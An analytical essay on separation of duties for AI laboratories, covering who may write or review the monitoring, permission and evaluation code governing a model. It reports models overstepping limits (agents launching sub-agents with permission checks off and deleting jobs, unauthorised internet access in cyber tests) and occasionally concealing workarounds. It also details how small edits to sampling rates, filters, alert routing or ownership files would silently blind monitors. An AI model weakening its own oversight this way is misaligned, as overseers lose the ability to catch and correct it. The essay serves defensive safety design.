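# Separating AI models that build oversight from the models it governs

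## What separation of duties is, and why AI laboratories now face the question

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. Accountants use it to prevent fraud, and armed forces use it to safeguard nuclear weapons. Computer security adopted it from both in the 1970s and 1980s. AI laboratories have a new use for it because their models now write much of their software, including some of the control code for those same models. Control code is the programs, prompts, settings and tests that monitor, limit or stop a deployed model. Laboratories now face the question of whether a model should be able to write, approve or release the control code that governs it.

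This has already come up at Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Evaluation infrastructure is the programs that give a model its test tasks, run its attempts and score them.

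Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, could influence the systems built to measure it. The company did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it considered models produced by its current training methods unlikely to have dangerous misaligned goals that persist across situations, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It said it was monitoring the problem and developing mitigations.

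Anthropic uses these tests to decide which protections a model needs before release. One question was whether Opus 4.6 could automate the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic had set scores in advance below which the answer would be an easy "no", but the model had roughly reached them, so the company relied on qualitative judgement and a survey of 16 employees. A scoring bug that lowered the results by a few points would have made the decision look easier than it was.

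In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed a complaint from the forecaster Peter Wildeford that Claude models, including Opus 4.6, were doing so much of the evaluating. This is partly circular, because part of the evidence that Opus 4.6 has no bad goals comes from tests it may have helped to repair. Anthropic also drew on its experience with earlier models and on outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute. These sources provide decent evidence about the model's goals, but much weaker evidence that the scoring code was right.

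The human duties in the process were already well separated. Specialist teams wrote the capability report, a separate stress-testing team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision, so no one could complete the process alone. Yet the model was working on the tools that produced the numbers they all read.

### Where the rule comes from

The most direct form of separation of duties is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised parties to take part before an action goes ahead. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) gives the rule's purpose as preventing anyone who is alone with a nuclear weapon, or one of its critical components, from carrying out an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". This covers both mistakes and deliberate misuse. The instruction also allows for emergencies that immediately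 threaten people or the weapon's security, but war exercises don't count as emergencies.

Hardware can help enforce the two-person rule. *Two-man rule*, an online reference entry from The President and the Bomb, describes how the launch keys in American missile silos sit too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. US Air Force doctrine lists the two-person concept alongside permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without an authorised code. American safety rules have also required each of the two people to understand the task well enough to spot a wrong step.

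The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They called it "separation of privilege" and credited R. Needham with the observation two years earlier. A lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one, they argued, because the owner can give the keys to different people, organisations or even programs. After that, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. They cited bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as existing examples.

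The same paper contains a puzzle that fits AI models rather well. Looking up the permissions of a user named O'Hara isn't enough to tell whether O'Hara can get at a certain file, because O'Hara might be able to change those permissions. If not, O'Hara might be able to change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, a language model that has no access to a database but can edit the settings that deny it access can give itself access.

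Accounting's version of the rule reached computer security in 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a paper comparing military and commercial security policy. Military security dealt mostly with who may read a secret. Businesses cared more about who may change a record, and whether the record still matched what was in the warehouse. The paper had a quick effect. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers a three-day meeting that four professional and government bodies sponsored that October in response to it. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

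In Clark and Wilson's scheme, employees change important records only by running approved procedures. These keep the books consistent, for example by crediting one account whenever they debit another. Someone must certify each procedure by checking that it does what it should and nothing else. The scheme's most basic separation rule is that whoever certifies a procedure may not execute it. A person who could do both could certify a flawed procedure and then exploit the flaw, and the records would show only an authorised employee running an approved procedure.

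A company paying its suppliers shows what each split buys.

| Duties in different hands | Fraud the split makes harder | Error the split can catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placing an order; recording the delivery | A buyer orders from an invented firm and reports goods that never came | The buyer takes a short delivery for a full one |
| Entering an invoice; approving payment | A clerk enters an inflated bill and waves it through | A clerk enters the same invoice twice |
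| Making payments; checking the bank statement | A cashier pays a friend and hides the entry | A payment goes to the wrong account |
| Certifying the payment program; running it | A programmer leaves in a way round the approval step, then uses it | The program contains a fault that its author would never think to test for |

The Clark-Wilson certification rule, in the bottom row, carries over most directly to AI. Control code corresponds to the payment program. The overseen model, whose deployment a given piece of control code governs, corresponds to the clerk who has to work within that program. The builder model is the model that writes or changes the control code. In the Opus 4.6 case, the same model was both the builder and the overseen model, an overlap that the Clark-Wilson rule forbids.

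The rule allows a clerk to prepare some vouchers and sign cheques for other vouchers, as long as he never signs a cheque for a voucher he prepared. By the same logic, a model could write much of a laboratory's code without touching the part that governs its own deployment.

Separation of duties also has a known weakness, since two people can conspire to get around it. NIST includes it as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. According to the text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the control only helps to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". It asks organisations to divide functions among different people or roles, and to ensure that the staff who administer access controls do not also administer audits. It also asks them to consider all their systems together, since a violation can span several.

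STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, then define access permissions to match. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state government's version of the control, gives development and testing as examples of functions that different individuals perform. A model that repairs its own tests would fail that standard if a model counts as an individual. The people who drafted these rules did not have to decide whether two copies of one model count as two parties.

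### How a change gets into the code

At an AI laboratory, the duties to separate are mostly steps in changing code.

A large company keeps its software in a shared codebase, a collection of text files that can run to millions of lines. In a well-run company, nobody edits the shared copy directly. An engineer makes a private copy, changes it, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review. The pull request shows which lines would be removed and which would replace them, usually with a note on the purpose. Automated tests run on the new version. A colleague reads the change, perhaps asks for corrections, and approves it. The change then merges into the shared codebase, and someone later releases the new version to the machines that run it. Writing, approving and releasing a change are separate steps, like entering an invoice, approving it and sending the money.

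Companies appoint code owners for their more important files. A code owner is a named person or team that must approve any change to those files. If a laboratory made its safety team the code owner of a folder, the system that hosts the code could block any change to that folder from being merged until someone on the team had approved it.

Such a folder might hold a monitor, which is a program, often itself a language model, that reads a model's activity and flags what looks harmful. A simple monitor might consist of a model, a page of written instructions, and a threshold score above which a human gets an alert. The instructions and the threshold are text in the codebase, so anyone who can change the codebase can change them. For example, a pull request titled "reduce false alarms" might raise the threshold. This could be a sensible fix for a monitor whose alerts everyone now ignores, or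 it could stop nearly all alerts, and the reviewer can't tell which from the changed number alone.

### Why laboratories have to decide now

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported. It also covers merged code in general, so it doesn't show how much of the control code Claude writes, and it gives little indication of which parts of the code matter. Still, at 80% a laboratory can no longer assume that a person wrote any particular file. If it wants people to write its control code, it has to arrange that deliberately.

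Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives more direct evidence. It assesses a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which staff were using across research, training, security and deployment safeguards, both with and without frequent human interaction. Work on deployment safeguards is control code or very close to it. Anthropic already withheld one duty from the model, which had no permission to manage access controls. The company also wrote that no critical part of its research and development relied on Claude without checks such as human review of the work, validation of important results and review of pull requests. It expects this to change as models become more reliable, and it concedes that its safety argument will then weaken.

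The assessment covers six pathways by which a model's actions could later lead to serious harm. The one closest to control code is "targeted undermining of safety-relevant R&D", in which a model would take a small number of well-chosen actions, such as inserting a damaging bug or tampering with a few experiments to reverse their results. Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking this is unlikely to lead to major harm. It rates two as moderate: the model probably has no inclination to do this, and monitoring would probably catch clumsy attempts. It rates the third, the company's general habit of not trusting any one result too far, as weak.

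Anthropic adds that most of the damage would be reversible if someone caught it reasonably quickly, and that catching even a small share of attempts would be enough, because staff would then look for the rest. This seems right for a doctored experiment but less convincing for control code, because that code is used to catch such attempts, and a bug in a monitor also lowers the chance of noticing the next bug.

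### Sabotage, bias and error

A laboratory might bar a model from working on the code that controls it because it fears deliberate sabotage, unintended bias or error. All three concerns support the same rule, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Deliberate sabotage would mean that a model weakens a control on purpose. There is little evidence that current Claude models do this. Anthropic has moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six pathways. It did find that the model sometimes ignored instructions in order to get round technical obstacles, usually openly. In fewer than 0.0002% of completions, the model was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice, though this count includes only what the company's own automated monitoring detected. As for ability, Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 was better than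 earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors.

A model could bias its own control code in a consistent direction without planning to, simply because of inclinations it acquired in training. For example, a model that tends to work around obstacles may well "fix" a permission check that blocks a task by letting the task through. A model might also write tests for the kinds of misbehaviour it readily recognises and leave out the kinds it doesn't. Anthropic describes a general mechanism that could produce such biases, which it calls proxy misalignment, where training examples that each look harmless can together teach a model something nobody intended. Anthropic has also tested Opus 4.6 for self-preference, so developers already consider it possible that a model might favour itself. It is not known how often any of this affects control code in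 practice. The bias would be hard to spot in any single pull request, since each change would look reasonable and the problem would show only in the pattern across many changes.

Plain error is the least dramatic of the worries and has the most everyday evidence behind it. Evaluation code has bugs, whoever writes it. A month after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, because an improved cheating detector had flagged solutions that the old one missed, including 11 in one version of the test. The score on that version changed by about a quarter of a percentage point, and nothing suggests that Claude was to blame, but the case is typical of ordinary faults in evaluation tools. In its April assessment, Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that they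 were not a significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

Errors in control code are also unusually hard to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder explained half a century ago that normal use doesn't reveal a fault that opens an improper path, because people don't try improper paths in normal use. A monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report, since neither produces alerts. If the same model writes the monitor, writes its tests and reviews the change, it will quite likely overlook the same cases each time.

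Published risk ratings differ in which of these worries they cover. In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 listed "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations as one possible source of harm, alongside persistent and occasional dangerous goals. The April assessment of Mythos Preview excludes "honest mistakes" but includes harmful side effects of misaligned actions, whether or not the model intended them, so it covers some of the worry about bias.

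Within that scope, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In the later system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risks from deploying the model "remain low". That card also covers chemical and biological weapons, so the missing "very" probably doesn't mean Anthropic changed its mind.

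Separation may be worth the trouble even if these ratings are right. Companies split payment duties without suspecting the clerk of theft. The ratings also assume working controls. Anthropic cites monitoring as one reason it thinks targeted undermining is unlikely to cause major harm, and human review is part of why it thinks a model quietly underperforming on safety research would do limited damage. If a model could rewrite its monitor without independent review, Anthropic would have to reassess the rating without relying on that monitor.

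## Listing the code that governs a model

A rule that keeps a model away from its own control code needs a list of what counts as control code. NIST's AC-5 leaves that list to each organisation, and published frameworks don't specify who writes enforcement policies. The monitors are easy to list, but the settings around them are harder because many are a single number or line of text, and some are in files that nobody thinks of as safety work.

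Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's internal monitoring in enough detail to show how much depends on such settings.

### From a model's action to a researcher's desk

Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, meaning it works through a long task by taking many actions in a row. It acts through a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and edit files. Two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, read this activity and flag what looks dangerous. A second stage discards most of the flags and summarises the rest for researchers. Most of the monitoring happens after the model has acted, so it can reveal harm but can't prevent it.

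The completion-only monitor reads what the model writes, including its reasoning before it acts, but not the prompts it receives. For most internal users, it reads all output from the most common scaffolds and 5% of other output that contains both reasoning and signs of tool use. It flagged 1.2% of the traffic it monitored. Adding one sentence to its instructions could change that figure. If an engineer told it to ignore routine permission errors, researchers would get fewer false alarms, but they might also miss a model that kept trying to get around limits on its permissions.

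The prompt-and-completion monitor reads both sides of an exchange but covers a smaller sample. It reads 25% of the exchanges in which an agent on a common scaffold takes an action, 0.2% of other programmatic requests that show signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. It also reads everything the completion-only monitor flags.

A small edit to these rates can greatly reduce the number of tasks the monitor checks. If the monitor samples each action independently at rate *p*, the chance that it reads at least one action in a task of *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a ten-action task, that chance is 94% at a 25% sampling rate and 22% at 2.5%. The pull request would only move a decimal point, and nothing would crash after the change. Staff would still get flags, but from far fewer tasks. The code that sorts traffic into categories also belongs on the list, because a change there could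 move traffic to the 0.2% rate, at which the monitor would read some part of a ten-action task only 2% of the time.

Anthropic also changed this monitor from answering straight away to reasoning in writing first. In a test on 69 transcripts where Mythos Preview had achieved a side objective that the monitor was supposed to notice, the share it caught rose from 70% to 93%. The share of ordinary traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. The two sets of figures come from different stages of the model's deployment, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Switching the reasoning off again would still look attractive, because it would cut computing costs and probably remove most of the flags, and nobody would see the cases the monitor missed.

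The second stage discards about 95% of the prompt-and-completion monitor's flags as likely false positives. A tool summarises the rest, and around 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. Across the whole pipeline, researchers read roughly 50 trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) a week by hand. Raising the share of discarded flags from 95% to 97.5% would halve the number that get through, from 50 to 25 out of every 1,000.

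The summarising tool's priorities matter just as much. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The first stage flagged both incidents, which Anthropic says it would have liked to see, but neither reached researchers through the pipeline, probably because the second stage emphasises the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

Anthropic ran one simple test of this stage. It added five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise, in which staff played the attacker, to a day's traffic, and four passed through the stage. With so few transcripts, the true pass-through rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Anthropic ran no similar test on the flags from the completion-only monitor. It also acknowledges regularly updating the second-stage filters "without evaluating its effect on recall", where recall is the share of harmful cases caught.

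This habit is understandable, since the filters exist to remove junk and new kinds of junk keep appearing. But any edit to a filter can change the share of harmful actions that a laboratory's researchers hear about, so the laboratory could guard every line of its monitoring program and still not know that share. For separation, the filters need the same protection as the program.

The pipeline's prompt-and-completion monitor has moved to Opus 4.8 since April, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the company's later risk report. The post adds that the main sampling rates are the same and that about 50 trajectories a week still go to manual review. Replacing a monitor's model can take a one-line edit, but it changes how the monitor decides what to flag.

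Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. If researchers still read about 50 trajectories a week, the filters probably have to discard a larger share of the flags. Anthropic also added a real-time classifier to its evaluations. When a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier's settings belong on the list too, and a mistake in them could have faster consequences because this control acts before harm occurs.

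### Controls outside the monitors

Permission lists and sandbox settings determine what a model can reach (a sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment). Some of these controls are in places that few people compiling a list of safety code would think to include, such as old instructions for starting an agent. ai.rud.is describes an incident from the August report in which an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

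The list should include logs because investigators need them when everything else has failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a flag meant only for internal use switched off both the logging and the classifiers that block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges in that time. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. An auditor who examined only the classifier would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

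Alert routing is easy to overlook because it may be a single line that names a message channel. If that channel is closed in a reorganisation, the monitor keeps raising flags but nobody reads them.

Security tests are also control code. Anthropic runs automatic tests on new infrastructure code, for example to check that two machines that should not exchange traffic still can't. Deleting such a test has no immediate effect, but a later mistake that it would have caught no longer triggers a warning. Anthropic also has a Claude model review proposed code changes for obvious vulnerabilities and for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. The reviewer's instructions are control code too. Opus 4.6 helped debug another piece of control code, which runs and scores the tests used in release decisions.

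The file that names the code owners must also list an owner for itself. Otherwise, one pull request could remove the safety team as owner of the monitor's folder and the next could change the monitor, and both would look properly approved. This is the same problem as Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara puzzle.

A good list would also record who may read each file. Anthropic concedes that its monitoring relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". A model that knew certain strategies could get past the monitor most of the time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find them, because it doesn't know the monitor's weaknesses and has no feedback to practise with. A model that debugs the monitor could gain that knowledge and feedback, even if a human checked every line it wrote. So this part of Anthropic's safety argument seems to depend on keeping the model from reading these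 files as well as from changing them.

### Indirect dependencies, and where to stop

Control code also relies on code written for other purposes. A monitor might use a shared library, which is code that many programs use, to split long transcripts into readable pieces. If a new version of the library drops the last piece, the monitor won't receive the part that shows how the task ended. Build tools turn source code into programs that machines can run, and a faulty one could produce a monitor that differs from the version the reviewer approved.

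When the monitor is a language model, it depends on its training data too. One of the six pathways to harm in Anthropic's April assessment is a model poisoning the training data of future models. The company rates its data review and related safeguards as only a weak protection against this. A model that helps prepare the training data for a future monitor is helping to shape its successor's control code, and perhaps its own if it is still deployed when that monitor is in use.

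A setting in the overseen model's training system can weaken a monitor even if no one changes the monitor itself. Anthropic's monitors read the model's written reasoning, which is most useful when the model writes down what it is actually considering. Grading that reasoning during training could teach the model to hide what it is considering, so Anthropic works hard to avoid it. It still found that a fraction of its training runs had graded the reasoning by accident, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations.

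Following every dependency to its end would bring in the operating system, the chips and eventually most of the company's software. Engineers can reasonably stop at the point where a change can no longer affect a control without notice. They can create that point by pinning, which means writing the exact version of each library and tool into one of the control code's own files. Other people or models can then keep changing the library, and the monitor will use the old version until someone edits the pinned number. That edit is a change to control code, so the library itself can stay off the strictest part of the list. A laboratory can pin the model behind a monitor in the same way.

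Pinning a version doesn't show that it works well. A laboratory could check this by sending known harmful transcripts through the whole pipeline after each change to a control file or a pinned version, and counting how many reach a researcher. Anthropic's test with five transcripts was a small version of this for one stage. Running a larger set whenever someone edits the second-stage filters would give the company an estimate of recall, which it currently lacks. The test transcripts would need protection too, because an engineer or a model that could see them might tune the filters to let through those transcripts and little else.

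### Three tiers and a test for each

Three tiers are probably enough, with pinning as the stopping point. Whoever classifies a file should imagine the worst version of it that would still run, because the list has to cover future changes as well as the one under review.

- Tier 1 is control code. Does the file itself set what the model may do, what the monitors record and flag, who hears about it, or who may change any of this?
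- Tier 2 is supporting code. If the answer to the tier 1 question is no, could the worst version of the file still make a tier 1 control behave differently?
- Tier 3 is everything else. Would every control work as before, even with the worst version of the file?

The full rule applies to tier 1, in whatever form the laboratory chooses. A model could write tier 2 files, as long as the laboratory pins them and runs the transcript test before updating the pin. Ordinary code review is enough for tier 3. The files below are invented, but most resemble parts of Anthropic's system.

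| Example file | Tier | What its worst version could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions for a first-stage monitor | 1 | The monitor ignores a whole class of harmful actions |
| Sampling rates | 1 | The monitor reads almost nothing and reports no errors |
| Second-stage filters | 1 | Real warnings disappear along with the false alarms |
| Alert routing | 1 | Flags go to a channel that nobody reads |
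| Agent permissions and sandbox network rules | 1 | The model can reach systems that its task doesn't require |
| Scoring code for a test that informs release decisions | 1 | A dangerous model gets a reassuring score |
| Code owners file | 1 | The safety team loses its say over the other tier 1 files |
| Library that splits transcripts into pieces | 2 | The monitor never sees the end of a long task |
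| Build script for the monitor | 2 | The monitor that runs differs from the one that staff reviewed |
| Labelled examples for training a blocking classifier | 2 | The next version of the classifier lets through what it should block |
| Program that charts training speed | 3 | Staff misjudge the speed of training, and every control still works |

Some files are in tier 1 only because of how a laboratory has built its systems. The old instructions that led an agent to start other agents without permission checks would have belonged there. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented this bypass. Once no instruction file can switch off the checks, those files can move to a lower tier, where models can edit them much more freely. Changing the system so that scattered files can't disable a control is often a better way to shorten the list than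 arguing over each entry.

### Too narrow and too wide

If the list is too narrow, a laboratory may protect its best-known controls and leave other oversight code unprotected. Anthropic's April pipeline, for example, did not cover most of its evaluations. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

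The first search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic reported in a later assessment. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz took the episode as a reason to doubt the company's confidence that its monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model. His doubt seems fair for evaluations, though the pipeline found several of the most important dangerous actions in Mythos Preview's internal use.

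The faulty setting was in an outside partner's environment, so a code owner at Anthropic might never have seen it. The list therefore needs to include controls that other organisations run, and those controls need a check other than review by a code owner. Anthropic now asks partners that test models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify their sandboxes before every evaluation.

The opposite error is to put everything connected with safety in tier 1. This slows the work down and can overwhelm reviewers. Something similar happened with Anthropic's training environments, the tasks on which it trains its models. By spring 2026, faulty environments were turning up faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say that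 overload caused these mistakes, but long queues are unlikely to make reviewers more careful.

A list that blocks routine work also leads people to ask for exceptions. An exception is a setting that someone can apply too broadly, as happened with the flag that switched off the biological classifiers. A laboratory that grants exceptions should put them in tier 1 and give each one an expiry date. If the same file keeps needing exceptions, someone should repeat the tier 1 test on it, because it may belong in tier 2.

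## Deciding who counts as an independent party

Once a laboratory has listed its tier 1 files, it has to decide who may check changes to them. This is harder to decide with AI models than in a payments office, where the clerk and the cashier are obviously two people. A laboratory can start a second copy of a model in seconds, and whether that copy counts as a second party depends on why a second party is required.

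People want an independent reviewer because it probably doesn't have the same reason to cheat as the builder, and probably won't make the same mistake. A reviewer can meet one of these conditions without the other. Two honest accountants who learned from the same teacher may misread the same tax rule, and two thieves with different skills may both want to open the same safe. A laboratory therefore needs to know whether each candidate reviewer shares the builder model's blind spots and whether it shares the builder's aims.

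Researchers can measure shared blind spots by giving models many of the same tasks and counting the ones they all fail. Shared aims are much harder to measure, because a model disposed to cover for another would presumably behave well whenever it recognised a test.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that two reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw with probability *p*, and that their misses have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one reviewer's miss gives no information about the other's. If *r* is 1, they always miss the same flaws. The chance that both miss a flaw is

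*p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term, *p*², is the chance that both reviewers miss if they are independent. The second is the extra chance from correlation. It is the covariance of the two misses, which equals their correlation times *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*.

If two reviewers each miss *p* = 10% of flaws, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share of flaws that both miss is 1% at *r* = 0 and 5.5% at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 1 it is 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. When the first reviewer misses a flaw, the chance that the second also misses it is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), which is 10% for independent reviewers and 55% at *r* = 0.5.

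Correlation matters more when the reviewers are good. If each misses 1% of flaws, increasing the correlation between their misses from *r* = 0 to *r* = 0.5 makes the joint miss rate about fifty times higher, from 0.01% to about 0.5%. It can also make sense to choose a worse second reviewer if their misses are independent of the first's. When the first reviewer misses 10% of flaws, an independent second reviewer who misses 30% brings the joint rate down to 3%, compared with 5.5% for one who misses 10% but whose misses correlate with the first's at *r* = 0.5.

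A single value of *r* doesn't show how *r* varies between kinds of flaw, though. Two reviewers might have an *r* near 0 for typos and near 1 for a kind of flaw that neither has learned to detect. And if a builder model hid a flaw on purpose and the reviewer shared its aim, both would let the flaw through every time, regardless of how well they caught ordinary bugs.

### Programs that fail together

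Engineers once hoped to get independence through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system runs all the versions at once and takes the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they do.

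Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

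The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. At those failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

Using two universities didn't do much to make the programs' failures independent. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would be expected to share less than one failure. The correlation between their failures is about 0.59.

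About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been corrected through earlier use. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests remove the one-off slips and leave the common misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, a second code reviewer is less useful, because tests have already removed many of the flaws that one reviewer would catch and another would miss.

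This was one experiment on one short program, with students as the programmers, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed what they did.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They kept the original specification and tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, with models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the same kind of 200-test screen. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their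 failures had been independent. These shared failures occurred across programming languages and coding tools.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. A specification for control code probably has more of these parts than one for a radar program. If a team asks for a monitor that flags "suspicious" network activity, a builder model and a reviewer from different companies could easily read that word too narrowly in the same way.

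Extra versions still helped. The average single program failed 387 times in a million, while the average group of three, voting by majority, failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group average would have been below one. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures in a million, slightly more than the average single program. So voting mostly either removed the failures or did very little, depending on whether two of the three programs shared a bug.

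### Judging other models' work

Those experiments measured programs, and a reviewer judges work instead of producing it. Two studies from 2025 come closer to that.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% of the time on the larger one. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and about 13%, respectively.

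Being from the same company raised agreement between models surprisingly little, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. Accuracy made a bigger difference on the smaller leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the larger leaderboard, the increase was about 5 points. Models from different companies may also be nearly the same. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

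These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while *r* depends on how often both are wrong, so they are not values of *r*. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to *r*. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given the two models' accuracies, from their observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest value it could take. For yes-or-no judgements by two reviewers with the same miss rate, this measure equals *r*.

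In one study, nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. This is partly because more accurate models also tend to be more like the judge, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A code reviewer with this tendency would be more likely to pass errors it would have made itself.

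Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If that has continued, reviewers from different companies are getting better but less independent, and under the formula these changes partly cancel out.

More recent evidence supports this, although it comes from a narrow subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. This is a reason not to let a panel of models approve changes to control code by majority vote. If any single objection sent a change to a human, the laboratory could catch problems that most of the panel missed, but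 it would also get more false alarms.

All three of these studies used exam-style questions, and code review is a different task. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), research on model-written code has mostly measured correctness, diversity and quality, none of which shows whether separate programs fail together. So there is decent evidence that *r* between capable models is well above zero, but not enough to say whether it is 0.2 or 0.7 when they review a change to a monitor.

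A laboratory could estimate *r*, the correlation between two reviewers' misses, by planting 200 known flaws in practice pull requests and recording which ones each reviewer misses. If two reviewers each miss 20 flaws and their misses are independent, they should have about 2 misses in common. If they have 11 in common, *r* is 0.5. This would give a better estimate than any leaderboard, although planted flaws may be easier or stranger than natural ones, and the exercise only measures shared blind spots.

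### Judging its own work

A model reviewing its own code might miss the same problems it missed when writing it, and might also judge the code too leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) isolated the leniency in *Self-Attribution Bias* by having models rate the same piece of work in different contexts. In the baseline, a user submitted the work in a new conversation. In the other versions, the model rated the work in the same reply that produced it, or in answer to a follow-up question. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

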